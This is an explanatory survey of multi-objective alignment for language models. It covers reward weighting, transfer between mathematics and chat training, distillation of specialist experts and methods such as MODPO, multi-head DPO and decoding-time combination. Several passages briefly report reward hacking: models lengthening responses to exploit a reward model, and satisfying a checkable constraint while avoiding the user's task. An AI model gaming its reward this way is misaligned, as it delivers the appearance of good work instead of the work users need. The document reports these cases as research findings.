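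Shen and colleagues reject a single universal target because they think alignment goals vary between people, communities and contexts. They want users and deployers to have clearer control over the trade-offs, but acknowledge that poorly chosen settings can still cause undesirable behaviour. Users and deployers may also disagree. A company may want its tutor to keep students on the platform, while a student may want a quick answer.

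Evaluation also involves weighting the objectives, and this weighting can differ from the one used in training. In the safety experiments with RACO, the judge's instructions put harmlessness first, even when it compared models trained with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. A high win rate there reflects the judge's priorities rather than those set by the training weights.

Some interests never receive a weight because nobody measures them. In MINT's negotiation experiment, the task progress score measures how good the deal is for the seller, and the emotional score rewards the seller's warmth towards the buyer, but no score measures whether the buyer pays a fair price. Changing the weights on these two scores can make the seller tougher or friendlier, but it can't add the buyer's interest in the price to what is being optimized.

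A weight also can't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. Suppose an engagement judge adds 0.2 for a better explanation and 0.3 for cheerful filler. With a weight of 0.5, these bonuses become 0.10 and 0.15, and with a weight of 0.1 they become 0.02 and 0.03. The bonus for filler is 1.5 times as large in both cases. A lower weight reduces the harm, but it reduces the incentive to explain well by the same proportion.

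Rule-based rewards can also have this fault. In one setting that Lu and colleagues tested, every response passed their rule for clear reasoning, so the average clarity score was 100%. More weight on clarity could not raise that score, even if students still found the explanations confusing.

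## Training on checkable and open-ended tasks together

When each prompt has only one reward, the balance between objectives depends on the mix of prompts and on transfer, the effect that training on one kind of task has on the other. If training on mathematics also made a model better at conversation, a developer might hardly need chat prompts, but if it made the model worse at conversation, the developer would have to preserve that skill while teaching mathematics.

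### How much carries over

Yin and colleagues measured transfer by comparing training runs that differed only in the reward and the source of the prompts. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as a chat assistant. All runs used the same PPO settings and made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts, sampling one response per prompt on each pass.

The prompts were competition problems from MATH, web questions on many subjects with reference answers, or open-ended requests from UltraFeedback. Some runs used a verifier to score the answers, and others used an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer. For runs that used both, the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale.

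| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 |
| Half of each, both rewards | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 |
| Half of each, reward model only | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 |

All figures are percentages. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and the AIME column averages scores on the 2024 to 2026 exams. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an LLM judge prefers the model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length.

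Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training with a verifier transferred less well to chat, producing less than half the gain on AlpacaEval 2 that chat training did. Both kinds of training raised scores on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, by about 24 points.

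The reward model made little difference without suitable prompts. Replacing the verifier with it on the same mathematics problems raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 29.9 to 34.3, while the same change on the web questions raised it from 35.1 to 47.8. Correct solutions to a competition problem probably differ little in ways a reward model can detect, whereas answers to a broader question can also vary in completeness and clarity.

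Some of the gains may come from abilities that the base model already had but used unreliably. After one pass through the mathematics problems, a model solved 7.3% of HumanEval, compared with 58.5% for the base model, but after 15 passes it solved 82.9%. The researchers attribute such early scores mostly to how quickly each run learns the response format. The improvement in mathematics looks more substantial, because the share of MATH500 answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, and formatting errors were rare from the start. But mathematics training with a verifier left the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, unchanged at 43.4%.

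### Does mathematics crowd out conversation?

Mixing the two kinds of prompt kept the gains in mathematics, but the model trained with both rewards scored only 46.5 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.2 for chat alone. The mix contained half as many chat prompts as the chat-only run. When chat-only training was cut to 3,000 prompts and half as many updates, the model scored 46.4. This model and the mixed one had both trained on about 30,700 chat responses (30 batches of 1,024 chat prompts, and 60 batches with roughly 512 each). Mathematics therefore seems to have lowered the chat score only by taking the place of some chat training.

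Yin and colleagues conclude that using a verifier in mixed training helps a little with competition mathematics but makes the model somewhat worse at conversation. The evidence for the loss in conversation is stronger than the evidence for the gain in mathematics. When they repeated the mixed training under one reward model with another random seed, the trained model scored 80.6 on MATH500, 14.4 on AIME and 52.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Its mathematics scores were about the same as those of the model trained with a verifier, but its AlpacaEval 2 score was still 6 points higher.

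The researchers also ran the two kinds of training one after the other, with a full 15 passes in each stage. Training on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model gave 83.2 on MATH500, 14.7 on AIME and 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. The reverse order gave 80.4, 13.2 and 52.2. Scores for each skill were slightly higher when it was trained first, the opposite of what one would expect if the later stage erased the earlier one.

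The order of the stages made little difference, however. The two orders differed by 14 problems on MATH500, but the two runs of the same mix differed by 10. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended requests, the two orders scored 80.3 and 80.2. The score of 83.2 on MATH500 also isn't evidence that training in stages works better than mixing, because the staged models trained for twice as long.

The main asymmetry also appeared in a larger model. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 82.4 on MATH500, 13.5 on AIME and 35.6 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on mathematics with a verifier, and 81.0, 15.7 and 63.6 after chat training. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the 4-billion-parameter models much lower scores on AlpacaEval 2 but ranked them in the same order, with 21.9 after chat training and 8.9 after mathematics training. Neither check included the mixed or staged runs.

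These models had at most 8 billion parameters and trained on responses of up to 3,072 tokens, without the long written reasoning that many current models produce. They also had no safety training, so the results don't show whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests would still do so after a mathematics stage.

### When chat training damages mathematics

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found very different transfer. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already trained as an assistant, and used online DPO, which builds each training pair from responses the current model has just written. A mathematics pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer, while a chat pair contains the responses with the highest and lowest reward-model scores. The rewards are used only to select the pairs, so the different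 scales of the verifier and the reward model don't matter.

For the mixed run, the researchers put mathematics problems and real user requests to ChatGPT into the same batches. They used twice as many mathematics prompts (100,000) as chat prompts (50,000) because about half the mathematics prompts yielded only correct or only incorrect answers, and each pair needed one of each. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks.

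| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both in each batch | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training lowered the MATH500 score by 12 points here but raised it in the experiments by Yin and colleagues. The order of the stages also mattered far more here than in those experiments. A model trained on chat last lost all its gain in mathematics and fell below its starting point. Reversing the order preserved most of the gain and produced better conversation scores than training on chat alone. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that a correctness signal helps on these chat benchmarks because the benchmarks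 include requests for mathematics and code.

The choice of a Llama model with assistant training can't fully explain the difference, because Yin and colleagues found that chat training also raised the MATH500 score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 43.6 to 47.2. The reward model and the length of training are more likely causes. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat-only run used 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes, compared with 15 for Yin and colleagues. The model's responses also grew longer during that run, as it exploited the reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher. Yin and colleagues used a newer reward model, and suggest that a strong reward model's scores may partly reflect whether the reasoning is correct. An experiment that changed only the reward model would help to settle the question.

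Both studies found that mixed batches can improve both skills. In the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, the mixed model came within 1.4 points of the mathematics-only model on MATH500 and beat the chat-only model on both chat benchmarks. They describe the mixed models as better than the single-task models on all four tests, but the mathematics-only model had the highest scores in mathematics. The mixed model may also have done better in chat because its run used 50 times as many chat prompts as the chat-only run, rather than because training on mathematics helped.

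For a developer who has to train in stages, testing the model's mathematics performance throughout the chat stage is therefore more useful than a general rule about which stage should come first.

### Interference between two checkable tasks

Even two tasks with reliable verifiers can interfere with each other. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and on following instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. They sampled 32 responses to each test prompt and recorded the average success rate and the share of prompts with at least one success.

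Mathematics training raised Qwen3's average success on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one success fell by 9.8 points. To see how this can happen, suppose a model follows each of ten instructions 40% of the time. In 32 attempts at each, it will almost certainly follow every instruction at least once. If training makes it always follow five and never follow the other five, its average rises from 40% to 50%, but the share of instructions with at least one success falls to 50%.

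A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if its responses all fail or all succeed. When Wei and colleagues trained on instructions first and mathematics second, the share of mathematics prompts with both successes and failures fell from 33.6% to 1.6% in 20 steps. By then the model failed every attempt on about half the prompts, so it had almost no signal for learning to solve them.

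The researchers traced the problem to the first few tokens of the response. After instruction training, the model more often stated an answer immediately instead of deriving it step by step. Changing the opening changed how often the model found a correct solution, which suggests that it had switched to a poor way of starting rather than lost its mathematical ability.

In the reverse order, instruction training sharply reduced the mathematics score. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.12 mostly prevented this but gave the smallest improvement in following instructions. Wei and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

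Open-ended training may lose its training signal less often, since reward-model scores rarely tie, but it can still narrow the range of solutions a model can find. Yin and colleagues gave their models 32 attempts at each problem from three AIME exams. The base model solved 33.3% of the problems at least once, the mathematics model 38.9% and the chat model 36.7%. On the 2026 exam alone, the base model solved more than either trained model, but each exam has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence of harm.

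### How developers combine the two

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known recipe from 2025. DeepSeek-AI focused the first stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning, then mixed general prompts, with their own rewards, into the batches in the second stage.

Before the mixed training of Step 3.5 Flash, StepFun used reinforcement learning to train separate experts in areas such as mathematics, code, tool use and human preference. The experts then answered a broad set of prompts, and StepFun filtered out answers with faults such as mixed languages and excessive reasoning. It then fine-tuned a single student model on the remaining answers.

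StepFun then trained this student with both verifiable and non-verifiable rewards. It sampled 16 responses to each of 256 reasoning prompts and 8 to each of 512 preference prompts, or 4,096 responses of each kind. The company considers learning from experts more stable and efficient than combining all the domains directly through reinforcement learning. It reports gains from the final reinforcement learning, including 3.2% on a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, but these gains don't test that claim.

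*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model that the AI developer Reflection built from two experts. The "agentic expert" specialised in coding, reasoning and tool use, and the "alignment expert" in conversation, safety and following instructions.

The alignment expert learned from a mixture of checkable and judged rewards. For some instructions, a response earned a reward of 1 only if a Python program confirmed that it met the constraint and a judge confirmed that it addressed the user's request. Reflection added the judge because training with the program alone led the model to satisfy the constraint while avoiding the task. For example, if a user asked for a 100-word summary, any 100 words could earn full reward from the program alone.

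Reflection also observed interference between tasks. In some training exercises, the model had to ask a simulated user for missing information before it could use its tools. It then started to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The team reports that it reduced the problem by penalizing superfluous follow-up questions and asking for clarification instead of answering.

Separate experts make such problems easier to isolate. Reflection tried three versions of its recipe for conversational training. In the first, scores peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward model, and in the second they levelled off too soon. With a separate alignment expert, the team could revise the recipe without retraining the agentic expert.

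### Merging specialists by distillation

Reflection merged its experts by on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, and at every token the training program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of a specialist, the teacher. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,\,y}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{T}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

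where $\pi_T$ is the teacher for that response, $y_{<t}$ is the text written so far and $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. This is the same divergence that RLHF uses to limit drift, but with a teacher in place of the reference model and no reward term.

Suppose the teacher would begin a solution with a derivation 90% of the time and with an answer 10% of the time, while the student is equally likely to do either. The divergence is 0.51, and it falls to 0.04 if the student moves to 80% and 20%. The student gets this kind of feedback at every token, whereas a verifier gives it a single number at the end of the solution.

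Distillation also removes the need to put a verifier and a reward model on a common scale, because each is used to train a separate specialist and the student learns only from the specialists' probabilities.

StepFun's student, by contrast, learned from finished answers written by the experts. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) explains that recorded answers save computation, because the student doesn't have to generate its own during training, but teach it only about situations that the teachers reached. If the student makes an arithmetic slip that no teacher makes, recorded solutions won't show it how to recover. On-policy distillation can, because the teacher responds to the student's own text.

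Reflection used both methods. It first fine-tuned the student on the experts' training data and on answers the experts had written. Reflection reports that this fine-tuning alone did not recover the performance of both experts. During on-policy distillation, the agentic expert taught mathematics, coding and search, and the alignment expert taught conversation and safety. For instruction following and long documents, the program chose one of the two experts at random for each response.

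| Benchmark | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Merged student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |

A dash means the expert did not teach that kind of task. Across all 15 benchmarks, the student beat its better teacher on 11 and was at most 3.2 points behind on the other four. This is good evidence that one model can retain most of what two specialists learned.

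The comparison doesn't include open-ended conversation. Human raters preferred Beam to GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, 56.3% of the time. This suggests that the merged model converses well, but it doesn't show how much of the alignment expert's quality the model kept. Reflection also compared the student with its teachers rather than with a model trained on all the rewards together, so the results can't show that distillation is better than mixed batches.

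A merged model might also behave like one expert on some prompts and like the other on the rest, without combining their skills when a prompt needs both. Reflection tested for this by placing difficult reasoning problems in conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning performance. However, models sometimes ignored small changes to these prompts, such as a request for a different output format. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that gains in mathematics or in following instructions carried over only partly when a response had to get the mathematics right and follow the instructions, as almost every message from a mathematics tutor must.

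### Why developers choose specialists, and what remains unsettled

Several other developers now merge specialists in this way. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained domain experts separately and then combined them by on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), an independent technical blog, reports more than ten experts. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve, including specialists in human preference, safety and declining to answer. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, with verifier rewards turned off while the student learns from the specialists.

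Some developers say they chose distillation because joint training was difficult. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that a single reinforcement learning run did not easily achieve good performance in every domain. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) argues that joint training has to reconcile competing updates, while training in stages can make the result depend on the order of the stages. Experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Lanchantin and colleagues support the concern about order. The case against mixed batches is less clear, since they worked reasonably well in both controlled studies of chat and mathematics. However, those studies used small models and two kinds of task, and balancing a dozen domains in a much larger model may be harder.

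One drawback of distillation is that a developer has to train and store every specialist. Solar Open 2's twelve specialists have 250 billion parameters each and can't all fit in GPU memory, so the system swaps them in as needed. The student also learns to imitate any bad behavior that a specialist learned from a faulty reward model, because nothing checks the specialist's behavior against an outside standard during merging.

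Distillation does not guarantee a balanced result either. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) merged specialists at three model sizes and found that the student did no better than one that learned from the best single specialist. The merged student gained little from the mathematics specialist in particular. Feedback on following instructions varied several times more than feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the updates, much as a reward with a wide range dominates a plain sum of rewards.

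The study addresses this by rescaling the feedback from each domain by its measured spread. Most of the improvement came from reducing the influence of instruction following, and fixed weights close to the measured values worked about as well. A developer could therefore measure the spread once and set the weights in advance, but would still have to decide how much each specialist should count.

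## Models whose balance can be set after training

A student model distilled from several specialists has a fixed balance between its objectives, but users may want different balances. Someone revising the night before an exam probably wants short, correct solutions, while someone new to the topic needs more explanation. Several methods therefore train a model once and let developers or users choose the weight of each objective when they use the model.

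### Why fixed weights require a model for every balance

Many of these methods build on DPO, the method of learning from preference pairs that MINT and RACO also use. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

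Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Let

$$\Delta_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

measure how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred response $y^+$ and away from the rejected one $y^-$. In this notation, the DPO loss is $-\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta)]$.

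Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended DPO to several objectives. Their method, MODPO, trains on preference pairs for one objective $k$ and uses reward models for the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\Delta_\theta - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i \ne k} w_i\big(r_i(x,y^+) - r_i(x,y^-)\big)\right)\right].$$

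Suppose labellers choose the more helpful of two responses 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO on helpfulness alone would settle at $\Delta_\theta = 10$, in favour of that response. Now suppose a safety reward model scores it 3 points lower than the other response, and both objectives have a weight of 0.5. MODPO would settle at

$$\Delta_\theta = \frac{0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 3}{0.1} = -10,$$

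in favour of the safer response.

In theory, MODPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards, but it takes less compute. Training one model on safety data took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. For long-form question answering, the figures were 9.4 and 34.0. In safety tests with simulated labels, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good overall, although reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. MODPO did consistently better in question answering. Zhou and colleagues suspect that combining two discrete question-answering rewards with a continuous preference score made reinforcement learning noisier.

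The MODPO experiments relied on automatic evaluators, used at most three objectives and did not cover mathematics or multi-turn dialogue. MODPO's loss also includes the objective weights, so every new balance requires another training run. If a developer varies the weights in steps of 0.2, two objectives have 6 possible weightings and five have 126.

### One network with an output layer for each objective

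Shen and colleagues avoid this repetition in MAHALO by giving one model several output layers. The output layer of a language model converts its hidden state into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these logits into probabilities. Multi-head DPO, their training method, has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on preferred responses, then copy its output layer once for each objective, with small random changes so that the copies can develop differently. Each copy is called a head.
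2. Send each preference pair only to the head for the objective on which it was labelled. For a hidden state $h$, head $i$ computes the logits $z_i = W_i^\top h$.
3. Compute a DPO loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ for each head, with a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference.
4. Minimise the weighted sum $\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i \mathcal{L}_i$, where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the average over that head's pairs in the batch.
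5. When the model is in use, choose weights $w_i$ that sum to one and compute the next-token probabilities as $\operatorname{softmax}\big(\sum_i w_i z_i\big)$.

The training weights $\alpha_i$ stay fixed, and the experiments set them all equal. Only the weights $w_i$ can change afterwards.

The gradients for the heads and for the parameters $\theta_b$ of the shared network are

$$\nabla_{W_j}\mathcal{L} = \alpha_j \nabla_{W_j}\mathcal{L}_j, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i \nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L}_i.$$

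An honesty pair therefore can't directly change the helpfulness head. But every pair changes the shared network, where opposing gradients can still cancel, as they can in ordinary weighted training. Shen and colleagues argue that the cancellation does less harm here than in ordinary training, because the network can learn features that each head uses in its own way. A second head added only 7% to the memory their 7-billion-parameter model needed, so most of the parameters are shared.

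Suppose the model has to choose between two next tokens. The accuracy head gives the first token a logit 2 higher than the second's, and the engagement head gives it a logit 1 lower than the second's.

| Weight on accuracy / engagement | Combined logit gap | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 1.25 | 78% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0 / 1 | −1 | 27% |

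At equal weights, the first token remains more likely because the accuracy head has the larger gap. A head with more extreme logits can therefore have more influence than another head with the same weight, much as a reward with a larger spread can.

In the benchmark that measured the extra memory, an average response also took 13% longer with two heads (10.46 seconds compared with 9.26). But the model generated tokens at almost the same speed (66.7 per second compared with 67.0). These figures imply responses of about 698 and 620 tokens, so most of the delay seems to come from longer responses rather than the second head.

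A developer could avoid even the small amount of extra computation that running two heads requires. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, point out that combining the logits of linear output layers is equivalent to averaging the layers. If the weights given to the heads stay the same throughout a response, a developer can merge the heads beforehand and run an ordinary model.

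### How much the weights change in mathematics

Shen and colleagues report that changing the head weights smoothly adjusts the balance between the objectives. The table shows means and standard deviations over three runs. Ordinary DPO was trained on the pairs for both objectives together, and "merged parameters" is an average of two separately trained DPO models.

| Method | Accuracy | Engagement |
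|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.711 ± 0.009 | 0.501 ± 0.029 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.725 ± 0.005 | 0.716 ± 0.026 |
| MODPO | 0.728 ± 0.007 | 0.737 ± 0.007 |
| Merged parameters | 0.726 ± 0.005 | 0.735 ± 0.008 |
| Multi-head, accuracy 1 / engagement 0 | 0.735 ± 0.007 | 0.867 ± 0.009 |
| Multi-head, 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.735 ± 0.015 | 0.864 ± 0.009 |
| Multi-head, 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.725 ± 0.012 | 0.873 ± 0.007 |
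| Multi-head, 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.719 ± 0.018 | 0.877 ± 0.011 |
| Multi-head, 0 / 1 | 0.727 ± 0.008 | 0.884 ± 0.006 |

Multi-head training improved engagement, but changing the weights afterwards had little effect. Engagement rose by at least 36 percentage points over the untrained model under every weighting, and varied by only 2 points between weightings. Accuracy varied by 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500, which is within the standard deviation of some of these results. Accuracy was lowest at a weighting of 0.25/0.75, rather than with all the weight on engagement.

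The accuracy head trained only on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, yet it scored 0.867 for engagement. Most of the improvement in engagement must have come through the shared network. The heads also started as near-copies of one another and probably had little opportunity to diverge in about 200 small updates. A user who turned engagement down to zero would still get a model almost as engaging as before.

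Every judge rated the equal-weight multi-head model as more engaging than the untrained model, but the size of the gain depends on the judge. Three people labelled responses to 100 of the problems and, by majority vote, rated 64% of the untrained model's solutions and 87% of the multi-head model's as engaging. Their individual ratings of the untrained model ranged from 39% to 80%. On the same sample, the original LLM judge gave 46% and 85%. GPT-4o, which judged responses to all 500 problems, found a gain of only 12.6 points, from 84.2% to 96.8%.

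### Where mixtures beat the specialised heads

For human values, the weights do not behave as a user would expect. The figures are again means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.580 ± 0.007 | 0.304 ± 0.007 | 0.189 ± 0.003 |
| Merged parameters | 0.613 ± 0.001 | 0.322 ± 0.005 | 0.215 ± 0.004 |
| MODPO | 0.618 ± 0.002 | 0.348 ± 0.001 | 0.233 ± 0.003 |
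| Helpfulness head only | 0.631 ± 0.005 | 0.347 ± 0.007 | 0.224 ± 0.010 |
| Honesty head only | 0.626 ± 0.005 | 0.352 ± 0.008 | 0.230 ± 0.005 |
| Truthfulness head only | 0.626 ± 0.001 | 0.346 ± 0.003 | 0.229 ± 0.006 |
| Helpfulness and honesty, half each | 0.641 ± 0.008 | 0.369 ± 0.007 | 0.246 ± 0.009 |
| All three heads, equal weights | 0.639 ± 0.004 | 0.369 ± 0.004 | 0.248 ± 0.007 |

The equal mixture scores higher than each head even on that head's own objective, so these results don't show that the weights control the balance. For example, moving all the weight to honesty would lower the honesty score from 0.369 to 0.352. The mixture is still a good default, and all the trained models in the table improved all three values, whereas PPO on an equally weighted sum raised helpfulness but lowered the other two.

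Averaging may help because it cancels some of the errors of individual heads, including the random changes added at the start. Scores on the objectives are also correlated (0.715 between helpfulness and honesty, 0.744 between honesty and truthfulness), so training for one often improves the others.

In Python tutoring, multi-head training had no clear advantage over ordinary DPO. The equal mixture scored 0.689 ± 0.007 for accuracy and 0.451 ± 0.013 for engagement, while ordinary DPO scored 0.704 ± 0.005 and 0.446 ± 0.013.

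### Conflicting pairs and five objectives

Correlated objectives are an easy test, so Shen and colleagues also assembled 7,500 preference pairs in which the more helpful response was less honest.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.580 ± 0.007 | 0.304 ± 0.007 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.340 ± 0.008 | 0.073 ± 0.002 |
| MODPO | 0.613 ± 0.004 | 0.339 ± 0.003 |
| Merged parameters | 0.607 ± 0.004 | 0.350 ± 0.001 |
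| Helpfulness head only | 0.620 ± 0.003 | 0.350 ± 0.004 |
| Honesty head only | 0.605 ± 0.007 | 0.360 ± 0.004 |
| Both heads, equal weights | 0.612 ± 0.010 | 0.353 ± 0.010 |

Here each head does best on its own objective, and the equal mixture scores between them. This is better evidence that users can control the balance, though the full range is only 1.5 points for helpfulness and 1 point for honesty.

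Ordinary DPO collapsed on these pairs. Shen and colleagues attribute this to contradictory preferences acting on one output layer. But if the same pair appeared once with each label, the combined loss would be lowest at $\Delta_\theta = 0$, where training started. Contradiction alone therefore doesn't explain why the model ended up so far below its starting point, and unstable training may have contributed.

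The comparison with merged parameters is more informative. Their scores were within 0.005 of the equal mixture's for helpfulness and 0.003 for honesty, and both differences were smaller than one standard deviation of the mixture's scores. Separate heads therefore didn't clearly handle the conflict better than merging, but they required only one model instead of two.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five heads, one for each of the two mathematics objectives and three human values. Accuracy rose from 0.711 to 0.725 and engagement from 0.501 to 0.859. Helpfulness rose from 0.647 to 0.653, honesty from 0.446 to 0.452 and truthfulness from 0.328 to 0.348. The gains in human values were much smaller than the roughly 6 points that the three-head model achieved. That model started from Llama, so it is unclear whether the additional objectives or the different starting model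 made the gains smaller.

### Other ways to keep the balance adjustable

The table compares the main alternatives for $M$ objectives. Some require little training but more computation when the model is in use.

| Method | Models to train | What runs for each token |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO | One for each weighting | One model |
| Multi-head DPO | One, with $M$ output layers | One network and its output layers |
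| Merging parameters | $M$ | One merged model |
| Combining predictions | $M$ | All $M$ models |
| Weights in the prompt | One | One model |
| Portfolio | A small selected set | One model from the set |

### Merging the parameters of specialists

Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, trains one specialist for each objective from the same starting model and averages their parameters:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\theta_i.$$

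The merged model runs as fast as a single specialist, and changing the balance only requires averaging the specialists again. But a service whose users want different balances at the same time would have to keep many merged models in memory.

Averaging parameters doesn't necessarily average behaviour, because a neural network isn't linear in its parameters. Suppose part of a network multiplies two parameters, which are 2 and 3 in one specialist and −2 and −3 in the other. Both products are 6, so the specialists behave identically, but averaging their parameters gives two zeros, whose product is 0. Shi and colleagues describe a similar failure in attention layers, which multiply two matrices whose signs can be reversed together. They also prove that averaging the parameters of models trained with the usual KL penalty isn't guaranteed to produce the optimal balance.

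Specialists that start from the same model usually stay similar enough to merge reasonably well, as they did in the MAHALO experiments. Merging had a clearer disadvantage in Zhou and colleagues' safety tests with simulated labels, where MODPO consistently achieved better trade-offs than merged DPO models.

### Combining the predictions of several models

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), the method that Shi and colleagues propose, combines the specialists' predictions instead of their parameters. Its justification comes from the KL-regularised objective. If each specialist is optimal for its own reward, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$, then rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

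$$e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta} = Z_i(x)\,\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

For the weighted sum of rewards, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\prod_i \big(e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}\big)^{w_i}$. Substituting the expression above gives

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\prod_i \left(Z_i(x)\,\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}.$$

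The reference model cancels because the weights sum to one, and the factors $Z_i(x)$ are the same for every response to a prompt. So multiplying the specialists' probabilities, each raised to its weight, gives the exact solution for whole responses and doesn't require access to the rewards.

If the specialists were trained with different penalties $\beta_i$, the product maximises $\sum_i (w_i/\beta_i)\,r_i$ instead. For example, if the weights $w_i$ are equal and the penalties are 0.1 and 0.5, the first specialist's reward counts five times as much as the second's.

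There are too many possible responses to calculate this product for each one, so MOD applies the rule to one token at a time and picks the highest-scoring token. For a single token, the rule amounts to a weighted sum of logits, the same operation that MAHALO applies to its heads. Applying it token by token is an approximation, because it ignores whether the specialists' predictions for later tokens will match.

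Suppose two specialists have equal weights and every response has two tokens. Both specialists give the opening tokens A and B a probability of 50% each. After B, their predictions are identical. After A, the first specialist continues with X 99% of the time, and the second continues with Y 99% of the time. For both AX and AY, the weighted product is

$$\sqrt{0.495 \times 0.005} \approx 0.05,$$

so the responses that begin with A have a total of about 0.10, compared with 0.50 for those that begin with B. The exact policy would begin with A only 17% of the time, because whatever follows is very unlikely under one specialist. Sampling token by token would begin with A 50% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working at the token level may reduce performance.

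In experiments with Llama-2-7B, MOD generally achieved better trade-offs than rewarded soups. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. Models retrained for each weighting balanced harmlessness with humour better than MOD did, and MODPO did slightly better than MOD on safety.

Another experiment combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other tuned on general feedback. This combination is a useful test because programs can check answers in coding and mathematics but not whether a response is harmful. Higher scores are better in every column except toxicity.

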